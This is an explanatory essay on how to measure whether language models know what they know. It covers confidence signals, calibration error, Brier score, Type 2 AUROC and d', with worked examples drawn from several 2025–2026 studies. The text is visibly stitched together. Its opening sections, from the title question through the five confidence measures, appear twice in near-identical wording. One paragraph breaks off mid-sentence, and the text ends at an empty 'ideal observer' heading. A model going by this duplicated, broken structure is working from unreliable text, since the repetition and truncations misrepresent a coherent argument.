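# Separating metacognition from memorisation and accuracy when evaluating language models

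## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she cannot recall a date and goes back to the chapter. John Flavell, who studied what children understand about their own memory, popularised the term in psychology in the 1970s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will produce an answer to almost anything, and their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones is different from its ability to answer correctly, and is harder to measure.

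This ability is useful because software built around a model can use the model's confidence to decide whether to search for documents, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, name two ways this can go wrong: an "illusion", in which the model judges that it can answer but gets the question wrong, and an "omission", in which it judges that it cannot but would have answered correctly.

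A model can score well on tests of metacognition for unrelated reasons. High accuracy inflates several of the usual statistics, and training data that already contained the test questions can inflate them too. The term "metacognition" also has no settled meaning. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, found researchers using it for simple reflect-and-revise prompting as well as for stricter notions from psychology. Attempts to measure metacognition mostly start from the stricter notions.

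### Monitoring and control

The standard framework comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Through monitoring, the object level informs the meta-level, and through control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Control yields no information by itself, so it needs monitoring to guide it, and poor monitoring leads to poor control. In one experiment the paper recounts, experimenters told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the students later recalled just 49% of the items.

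For a language model, monitoring means judging the quality of its own answers or knowledge. Control means acting on that judgement, for example by abstaining, delegating or revising.

Psychologists call the original task Type 1 and the judgement about one's own performance Type 2. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models decide whether a sentence was positive or negative (Type 1), then rate their confidence in that decision (Type 2). Each trial falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer was right and whether confidence was high or low. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls high confidence in a correct answer a Type 2 hit and high confidence in an incorrect answer a Type 2 false alarm. Measures of metacognitive sensitivity are all built from this cross-tabulation or from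 a version with more confidence levels.

These tests measure function and do not settle whether a model has any experience of being sure. Even in people, metacognitive performance is only loosely linked to conscious experience. Fleming and Lau mention patients who have a useful hunch that a stimulus is present but report no visual experience of it, and they point out that someone with vivid hallucinations could score badly while experiencing a great deal. Nelson and Narens had already proposed treating introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, examining where it is accurate and where it distorts instead of trusting the view as an astronomer would. This approach carries over well to machines, where a model's "90% sure" is treated as an output to check against the answer key.

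### What counts as the model's confidence

Researchers read confidence from a model in at least five ways, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. This *stated confidence* can be a percentage or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Models that haven't been trained to state their confidence tend to report high values. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B mostly reported values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

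In a *Yes or No self-report*, the evaluator asks the model whether it can answer a question, or whether its answer is true. The result can be a score between 0 and 1 rather than a plain Yes or No, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fu and colleagues ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divide the probability of Yes by the combined probability of Yes and No. In a similar method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer it has already produced and measures the probability it assigns to "true".

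*Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, measured without asking the model to assess itself. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not penalised for their length. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reported that token likelihoods generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Kim and Kang found that this depends on the text before the answer. When they kept the answers fixed and changed only that text, token probability did worse than stated confidence on average after the bare question, but better after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

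*Agreement between samples* requires asking the model the same question several times with some randomness switched on. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth group short answers that mean the same thing, then calculate the share that match the most common answer. This share measures how concentrated the answers are, so a model that repeats one mistake ten times out of ten gets a perfect score.

Finally, a *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that probes beat the stated confidence of the same five open models on facts, logic and mathematics. I would not read too much self-knowledge into that kind of result

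## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. John Flavell, who studied what children understand about their own memory, popularised the term in psychology in the 1970s. A student uses metacognition when she notices that she cannot recall a date and goes back to the chapter. A language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. For a model, the comparable ability is to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is different from answering correctly and harder to measure.

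This ability is useful because software built around a model can use the model's confidence to decide whether to search for documents, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) name two ways the model's judgement can be wrong. In an "illusion", the model judges that it can answer but gets the question wrong. In an "omission", it judges that it can't answer but would have been correct.

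A model can score well on tests of metacognition for unrelated reasons. High accuracy inflates several of the usual statistics, and so can training data that contained the test questions. Researchers also use the word "metacognition" for different things. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found it applied to simple reflect-and-revise prompting as well as to stricter notions from psychology. Attempts to measure it mostly start from the stricter notions.

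### Monitoring and control

The standard framework for metacognition comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object level. In control, it starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Control by itself yields no information, so it relies on monitoring and can fail when monitoring is poor. In one experiment the paper recounts, college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items.

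For a language model, monitoring means judging the quality of its own answers or knowledge. Control means acting on that judgement, for example by abstaining, delegating or revising.

Psychologists call a task Type 1 and the judgement about one's own performance on it Type 2. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had GPT-5 and two other models decide whether a sentence was positive or negative (Type 1), then rate their confidence in that decision (Type 2). Each trial falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the answer was right and whether confidence was high. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call high confidence in a correct answer a Type 2 hit and high confidence in an incorrect answer a Type 2 false alarm.

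These tests measure function and do not settle whether a model has any experience of being sure. Even in people, test performance is only loosely linked to experience. Fleming and Lau mention patients who have a useful hunch that a stimulus is present but report no visual experience of it. They also point out that someone with vivid hallucinations could score badly while experiencing a great deal. Nelson and Narens had earlier proposed that psychologists treat introspective self-reports as an optics specialist treats a telescope, examining them to learn where they distort, rather than simply trusting them as an astronomer may trust the view. This approach carries over well to machines, where a model's "90% sure" is an output to check against the answer key.

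### What counts as the model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least five ways. The most direct is to ask the model how confident it is, which gives its *stated confidence*. The answer can be a percentage or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Without special training, models tend to give answers near the top of the scale. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

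In a *Yes or No self-report*, the evaluator asks the model whether it can answer a question, or whether its answer is true. The reply can also give a graded score, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fu and colleagues ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divide the probability of Yes by the combined probability of Yes and No, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In a similar method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer it has already produced and measures the probability that the model assigns to "true".

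*Token probability* is how probable the words of the answer were under the model, and it doesn't require the model to assess itself. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that length does not affect the score. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reported that token likelihoods generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Kim and Kang found that this depends on the text before the answer, which they varied while keeping the answers fixed. Token probability did worse than stated confidence on average after the bare question, but better after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

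*Agreement between samples* requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth group short answers that mean the same thing, then calculate the share that match the most common answer. This measures how concentrated the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten gets a perfect agreement score.

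A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, usually to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that probes outperformed the stated confidence of the same open models on facts, logic and mathematics. This is evidence that the activations contain information about correctness. It does not show whether the model uses that information, since the researcher trained the classifier that extracts it.

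These signals are poor substitutes for one another. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three of them in five Qwen2.5 models. They found that stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with sample agreement and probes (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). Agreement and probes were moderately correlated, which is not very surprising because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict agreement. Results about a model's metacognition are therefore specific to both the model and the signal measured.

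Nelson and Narens distinguish prospective judgements, about an answer still to come, from retrospective ones, about an answer already given. Their "feeling of knowing" is prospective, as when a person who cannot recall a name judges whether she would recognise it. Kale asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models to estimate their chance of success before answering and again afterwards. He calls the later rating a "judgement of learning", but in Nelson and Narens's scheme it is retrospective confidence. The later ratings were better in nearly every setting, usually by a modest amount. The improvement was clearest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that the question alone does not.

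However, a model that has worked through more of a problem may still be no better at judging whether it can solve it. Fu and colleagues interrupted Qwen2.5-7B at successive points in its solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve each problem. As the solutions progressed, its scores drifted towards a firm Yes or a firm No. The researchers compared these scores with the model's final Yes or No, so the experiment measures how settled the judgement became, not whether it became more accurate.

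### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Researchers can measure three properties of a confidence signal. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Metacognitive bias* is a general tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of the item, and its simplest measure is average confidence. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Some psychologists treat bias and miscalibration as the same thing.

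Servajean and Servajean show how sensitivity and calibration can differ, using the example of a participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. The participant's sensitivity is perfect, since anyone who knew the pattern could sort the answers without error, but their calibration is very poor because the answers rated at 99% are never right.

The table below uses invented data to compare that case (Model B) with two others. All three models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right.

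| Question | Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | wrong | 90% | 99% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 99% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 99% | 60% |
| 9 | right | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 99% | 60% |

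**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. It takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The ideal ECE is zero. Model A has four answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right (gap 0.15), four at 70%, of which 50% are right (gap 0.20), and two at 50%, of which 50% are right (no gap). Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14.

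**The Brier score** is the average of (f − c)², where f is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For Model A the ten squared errors sum to 2.50, so the score is 0.25. Fleming and Lau give a decomposition that shows what goes into it:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and does not depend on confidence. Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, here 0.025. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distance between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, here 0.015. It is larger when the bins differ more in accuracy. Adding the first two terms and subtracting resolution gives 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.015 = 0.25.

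**Type 2 AUROC** (the area under the Type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Model A's six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. It scores 15 points on them, so its Type 2 AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same value is the area under a curve that plots the Type 2 hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each confidence threshold. Counting only the 90% answers as "high confidence" gives a hit rate of 3/6 and a false-alarm rate of 1/4; lowering the threshold to 70% gives 5/6 and 3/4. Joining such points produces the curve. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that an ordinary ROC curve concerns the Type 1 task instead.

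| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.396 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.392 | 0.24 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Model C reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It has the best ECE and Brier score of the three models, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. Model B's confidence distinguishes them perfectly, yet it has the worst ECE and Brier score. Bias can also change without affecting this ability. Subtracting ten points from each of Model A's confidence ratings would reduce its ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 and leave its AUROC unchanged.

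Real models show the same separation. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence, with targets based on agreement among its own samples. They trained one version on the raw agreement score and another on the accuracy observed at each level of agreement. Using observed accuracy lowered ECE by 0.27 and left AUROC essentially unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues found a less extreme case of Model C. On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence had about half the ECE of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but also half the resolution, because it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%.

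Type 2 AUROC is the natural measure of sensitivity, but it also depends on Type 1 performance, so psychologists developed a corrected measure, meta-d'.

### Three senses of memorisation

"Memorisation" can mean storing facts, test items, or statements about what is hard or what models can do. Each affects a metacognition score differently.

A model that memorises who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* gains ordinary knowledge, which raises its Type 1 accuracy, but it may not get better at judging what it knows. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on factual answers. Accuracy rose in all seven, while the AUROC of the Yes or No judgement fell in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above chance.

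Contamination occurs when the training data includes the test's questions or answers and the model stores them. Accuracy then partly reflects exposure to the test. The Type 2 score can also rise, because the model can reproduce a stored correct answer with high confidence.

A subtler problem is that training text includes remarks about which kinds of problem are hard and what language models do badly. A model that has absorbed the remark that chatbots miscount letters could rightly report low confidence on a letter-counting question without using any information about its own state. Liu and colleagues describe a general form of this objection, that apparent metacognition is a by-product of reproducing patterns in the training data. People rely on cues too. On the psychologist Asher Koriat's account, which Fu and colleagues take as their starting point, people infer a feeling of knowing from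 whatever cues come to mind. But an outsider who had read the same remarks about chatbots could predict the same failure, so a correct prediction of this kind is not evidence of privileged access, meaning information about the model's state that the model can use and an outside observer of its behaviour cannot.

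## Why is an accuracy or calibration score not enough?

The case for scoring metacognition separately has four premises. First, wrong answers and unnoticed wrong answers need different remedies. Second, people and software that rely on a model need to know which of its answers to trust, and they can't learn this from an overall success rate. Third, the usual scores mix the ability to answer with the ability to judge the answers. Fourth, a model can be good at one of these abilities and bad at the other, so a measurement of one is a poor guide to the other. These premises mostly hold, although the second supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

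### Different faults, different remedies

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) distinguishes the two faults by what would fix them. If a model can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, it needs better training data or a better architecture. If it can, but its confidence tracks that ability poorly, it needs recalibration rather than retraining.

Recalibration fixes only some monitoring failures. It replaces each confidence level with the actual accuracy of answers at that level. If a model reports 95% confidence in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, recalibration changes the 95% to 70%. The right and wrong answers in the group still have the same confidence score. This is why Steyvers, Belem and Smyth could improve calibration without improving sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Improving sensitivity requires a more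 informative signal, which may mean measuring confidence differently or training the model to judge itself.

Such training can work without adding any knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for correctly judging whether they knew the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, while its Type 2 d', a measure of sensitivity explained below, rose from 0.20 to 0.93. When Fu and colleagues trained models on facts, the result was mostly the opposite, with higher accuracy but lower AUROC. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed both the gain in Type 2 d' and the loss in AUROC.

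### Which answers to trust

Cacioli illustrates the need for a useful confidence signal with two imaginary models, X and Y. X reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Y is right 80% of the time, and it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. X has the higher accuracy and an ECE of zero. Y's ECE is 0.16, because its confidence is off by 0.05 on 80% of its answers and by 0.60 on the other 20%. A buyer comparing accuracy and ECE would choose X. But X's confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user find the 10% that are wrong. A user of Y can remove every error by discarding answers with confidence below 80%.

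The Brier score ranks X and Y correctly in this case (0.090 for X and 0.074 for Y, where lower is better), but the invented models in the previous section show that it doesn't do so reliably.

Cacioli concludes that ECE rewards the wrong model. Whether X is actually worse depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Over 1,000 questions, X earns 900 − 100*k*, and Y earns 800 if its user withholds the low-confidence answers. The models tie when *k* is 1, and Y wins when a wrong answer loses more than a right answer earns. X would be the better choice for a pub quiz, but Y would be better for checking drug doses. Y also saves work if a person can review doubtful answers, because the reviewer could catch every error by reading 200 of Y's answers but would have to read all 1,000 of X's.

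The same arithmetic partly supports the objection that raising accuracy helps more than improving metacognition. When *k* is 1, Y's perfect monitoring makes up for only a ten-point deficit in accuracy, and real monitoring is far weaker. If a model is already accurate and its errors do little harm, a few more points of accuracy may well be more useful than better metacognition. But extra accuracy does not show where the remaining errors are, and a model's success rate on a test may not hold for the questions its users ask.

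Cacioli has some evidence on this from 224,000 answers by four open models. When low-confidence answers were left out, the models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy, and the two rankings matched exactly. The gains did not follow the models' original accuracy. The exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four models have only 24 possible rankings and both quantities come from the same confidence data.

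A more basic objection is that only the reliability of the output matters, so a warning about a likely error need not come from the model itself. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to the end of November 2026, tested prediction from outside the model. Participants submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a benchmark question correctly, and the organisers ran it against responses they had never released. If code like this can flag errors reliably, a bank that uses a chatbot has little reason to care whether the chatbot can detect its own errors.

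That objection is largely right for deployment. Users need a signal that picks out the errors, but that need alone does not show that the model must supply it. Accuracy and calibration scores are still not enough, however, because an outside predictor can also score well without picking out the errors. The Stanford contest uses the Brier score, separately for each system. If a system is right 90% of the time, a predictor that gives 90% for every question gets a respectable score of 0.09. Evaluators would still have to measure how well the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones.

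The source of a signal matters more when the questions change. A predictor that has learned which past questions a model failed may help little with a new kind of question. A model with information about its own state could in principle do better, but this needs to be tested.

### How accuracy gets into the other scores

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration-based measures make a model look good at metacognition on easy tasks and bad at it on hard ones, even though only its success rate has changed. For example, a model that always reports 95% confidence and gets 93% of an easy test right has an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.07. If it gets 50% right on a hard test, both scores rise to 0.45. It reports the same confidence on both tests, and its Type 2 AUROC is 0.50 each time.

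Wang and colleagues want a separate score for metacognition because they regard its absence as the essence of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. That seems too strong, because a hallucination usually involves two failures. The model lacks the fact, and it fails to flag the gap. Better monitoring would address only the second failure, but the fact that there are two is a good reason to count them separately.

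Steyvers and Peters used Type 2 AUROC. Cacioli considers it an improvement on ECE but notes that it does not adjust for accuracy.

The mixing is easiest to see with Yes or No self-reports. *Raw agreement*, which Park and colleagues call raw alignment, is the share of questions on which the self-report matches the result: the model says it knows and answers correctly, or says it doesn't know and answers incorrectly. If *a* is accuracy, *H* is the share of correctly answered questions with a Yes (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of incorrectly answered questions with a Yes (the false-alarm rate), then

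raw agreement = *a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*)

A model that always says "I know" has *H* = 1 and *F* = 1, so the second term vanishes and raw agreement equals accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, its raw agreement is 90% even though it hasn't judged any question individually. A model that gets 10% right on a hard test can reach the same 90% agreement by always saying "I don't know".

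VIDRAFT's *Metacognition Leaderboard*, a public ranking of language models, does not use self-reports. Each question has four options: the correct answer, a tempting trap and two other wrong answers. The leaderboard ranks models by "trap_rate" and treats a lower rate as stronger metacognition. But trap_rate counts every failure to pick the correct option, not just choices of the trap, so it is the same as the error rate, or one minus accuracy.

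Trap questions have a rationale, since avoiding a tempting answer may require a model to check its first idea. But a model can also avoid the trap because it already knows the answer, and a ranking by trap rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Two models with the same trap rate tie even if one would have flagged all its mistakes and the other none.

The leaderboard also has a column from a separate free-writing test. It measures how much a model benefits from an add-on that reads its internal state to catch errors its own confidence misses. VIDRAFT warns readers never to compare the two columns across a row, yet provides a composite score that adds them. A model whose confidence is a poor guide to its errors may leave more of them for the add-on to catch, which would raise its composite score.

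### Type 2 d' in three commercial models

Park and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025, on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. A typical question is "Which city does David Soul come from?" They asked each model the question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer, so that it couldn't see its own answer and endorse it.

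Their main statistic is Type 2 d':

Type 2 d' = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. If a model says Yes equally often whether it is right or wrong, *H* and *F* are the same and d' is zero, however accurate the model is. If a model always says Yes, both *z* values are infinite, so researchers must adjust the rates slightly before calculating d'. Park and colleagues treat d' values around 0.5 as low, around 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

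They report accuracy, the share of Yes answers and the share of those Yes answers that went with a wrong answer. These figures are enough to recover *H* and *F*. For Gemini 3 Flash, the calculation goes as follows:

- Yes and wrong: 0.9634 × 0.0672 = 0.0647 of all questions
- False-alarm rate: 0.0647 ÷ (1 − 0.9268) = 0.884
- Yes and right: 0.9634 − 0.0647 = 0.8987 of all questions
- Hit rate: 0.8987 ÷ 0.9268 = 0.970
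- Type 2 d': *z*(0.970) − *z*(0.884) = 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68

The same steps give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hit rate of 0.844 and a false-alarm rate of 0.525, so its d' is 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95. The table lists these derived rates with the published figures and the raw agreement each model would have had by always answering Yes.

| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.24% | 92.68% | 93.19% |
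| Share of Yes answers | 92.59% | 96.34% | 82.20% |
| Raw agreement | 84.66% | 90.71% | 81.87% |
| Raw agreement if always Yes | 85.24% | 92.68% | 93.19% |
| Hit rate | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.844 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.768 | 0.884 | 0.525 |
| Type 2 d' | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Raw agreement ranks Gemini first, GPT 5.2 second and Claude last. Ranking by d' reverses the order, though Claude's lead over GPT 5.2 is negligible. When asked whether it knew the answer, Gemini answered Yes for 88% of the questions it got wrong, but it got so few wrong that this barely lowered its raw agreement. Answering Yes every time would have raised all three models' raw agreement, Claude's by more than eleven points.

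This odd result arises because saying No instead of Yes improves raw agreement only if the model gets more than half of those questions wrong. These models were right on most of the questions they claimed not to know (54% for GPT 5.2, 77% for Gemini and 82% for Claude). Claude's No answers are still informative, since its error rate was about 18% after a No and 4% after a Yes.

How useful that is depends, again, on what happens to the doubtful answers. Out of 1,000 questions, Claude would say No to 178, and 32 of its answers to those would be wrong. Throwing out all 178 would lose 146 right answers to avoid 32 errors, which makes sense only if an error does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Sending them to a human reviewer is more attractive, because the reviewer would find 32 of Claude's 68 errors, compared with about 12 in a random sample of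 the same size.

The comparison also supports the premise that accuracy and metacognitive ability can vary separately. Gemini and Claude differ by half a percentage point in accuracy but by 0.27 in d'. After the training described earlier, Qwen2.5-3B reached a d' of 1.02, higher than any of the commercial models, although its accuracy was only 51%.

Still, the gap between Gemini and Claude may not reflect a difference in sensitivity. Type 2 d' fully corrects for a model's general readiness to say Yes only if its confidence varies as much on right answers as on wrong ones. If confidence varied about 1.3 times as much on right answers, a single model could produce Claude's hit and false-alarm rates with a strict threshold for saying Yes, and Gemini's with a lenient one, without any change in its underlying sensitivity. A ratio near 1.3 is plausible, since Cacioli estimated it at about 0.85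 to 1.28 from the token probabilities of four open models on trivia questions. The same explanation is less plausible for the gap between Gemini and GPT 5.2, because it would require a ratio above 2.

High accuracy also makes d' harder to estimate, because the false-alarm rate depends entirely on wrong answers. Gemini gives only 73 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so researchers need a long test to estimate d' with any precision for a model this accurate.

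### When a rule of thumb is good enough

A model can get a high Type 2 d' by judging how hard the questions are instead of assessing itself. For example, a model might get 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones. If it outputs Yes for every easy question and No for every hard one, its hit rate is 45/60 = 0.75 and its false-alarm rate is 5/40 = 0.125, which gives a d' of 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82. That is nearly twice the best commercial result, and any outsider who could recognise the hard questions would get the same score.

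Park and colleagues accept that rules of thumb about difficulty can make a model's responses more reliable. Someone who wants to route hard questions to a stronger model may need nothing more. But such a rule stops working once the questions look equally difficult. On the easy half of the imaginary test, the model answers Yes 50 times and flags none of its five errors. The rule also can't detect an isolated gap, such as a single capital city that a model gets wrong when it gets all the others right. A working heuristic is therefore good enough for some applications, but its usefulness does not justify treating a high score as self-knowledge. Type 2 d' accounts for a model's tendency to answer Yes, but separating self-knowledge from judgements about the question requires other kinds of experiment.

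### Building tests for metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), an opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, argues that better metacognition would make AI systems more robust in unfamiliar situations, easier to explain, better at cooperating and safer. One of its examples of human wisdom is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Her expertise alone would not have led her to ask. On safety, the article suggests that a system with well-calibrated confidence and a good model of its own abilities could anticipate its failures and recognise high-risk moments. These arguments rely on analogy with people, and the article does not test them experimentally.

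Johnson and colleagues say confidence tasks can separate cognitive from metacognitive performance. But they consider the tasks narrow, because a laboratory question with one right answer has little in common with a family dispute or a business decision under deep uncertainty. To assess wisdom in situations like these, they think evaluators must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, since a system could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them.

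Google DeepMind researchers, who want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), take a different view of what to test. They connect AGI with the full range of human cognitive capabilities, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides into ten faculties, including metacognition. Metacognition here includes knowledge of one's own limits, monitoring (estimating whether an answer is correct, noticing errors, judging where a piece of information came from) and control, such as correcting an error. The framework deliberately covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. The researchers expect a serious weakness in any faculty to prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that such links still need to be demonstrated.

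The paper sets five requirements for test tasks. They should target specific abilities, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. They should ideally be private, since success on questions whose solutions a system has already seen is weak evidence of its general ability. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in how difficult they are for people, and also in structure and format, because quirks of one format can artificially raise or lower scores. Evaluators should then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and calculate the percentage of them that the system outperforms.

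Burnell and colleagues name metacognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, a survey of popular benchmarks, that most concentrate on remembering and understanding. They take the term "metacognition" from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, so their finding concerns the content of test questions, not whether confidence tracks correctness.

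To fill the gaps, DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle held a contest with $200,000 in prizes. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited entries in five areas, including metacognition, between 17 March and 16 April. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering the metacognition and executive functions tracks and winning a prize in the latter. zxsimon cautions that even if developers train a model to report well-calibrated confidence, the reported number may not influence what the model does next. zxsimon considered inferring confidence from bets instead.

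DeepMind's requirements help most with contamination and quirks of format. Metacognition is harder to target than most faculties because a confidence judgement is always about an answer, so a test of monitoring also tests something else, such as memory or reasoning. Comparing models with people does not remove this problem. A person might answer 60% of the trivia questions correctly and say "I know" for 85% of those and 15% of the others. Her raw agreement would be 85%, below Gemini's 90.71%, but her Type 2 d' would be 2.07, about three times Gemini's. Whether Gemini outperforms her at metacognition depends on the statistic, so good questions aren't enough, and the scoring must also help separate metacognition from other abilities. Type 2 d' removes much of the effect of a model's tendency to say Yes, but it still depends on how well the model performs the Type 1 task.

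## How can a metacognition score be corrected for accuracy?

A model that guesses every answer on a two-choice test will get about half of them right by chance, but its confidence ratings can't predict which ones. Fleming and Lau use this case to show that metacognitive sensitivity must be zero when Type 1 sensitivity is zero. As a model gets better at the task, it has more information for judging its answers, so Type 2 d' and Type 2 AUROC tend to rise with Type 1 performance even if the model gets no better at using that information.

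Removing response bias from a metacognition score does not remove its dependence on accuracy. Type 2 AUROC is free of bias in the confidence ratings, but Galvin and colleagues proved in 2003 that it still depends on Type 1 sensitivity and on any bias towards one of the two answers. Type 2 d' also assumes that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau explain that this can't be true if the evidence behind the answers is itself normally distributed with equal variance.

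Psychologists sometimes avoid the problem by adjusting the difficulty of the task until everyone performs equally well. This is awkward with language models, which usually all take the same fixed test. The alternative is to calculate how much metacognitive sensitivity a given level of Type 1 performance allows, then compare the model's measured sensitivity with that amount.

### The ideal observer

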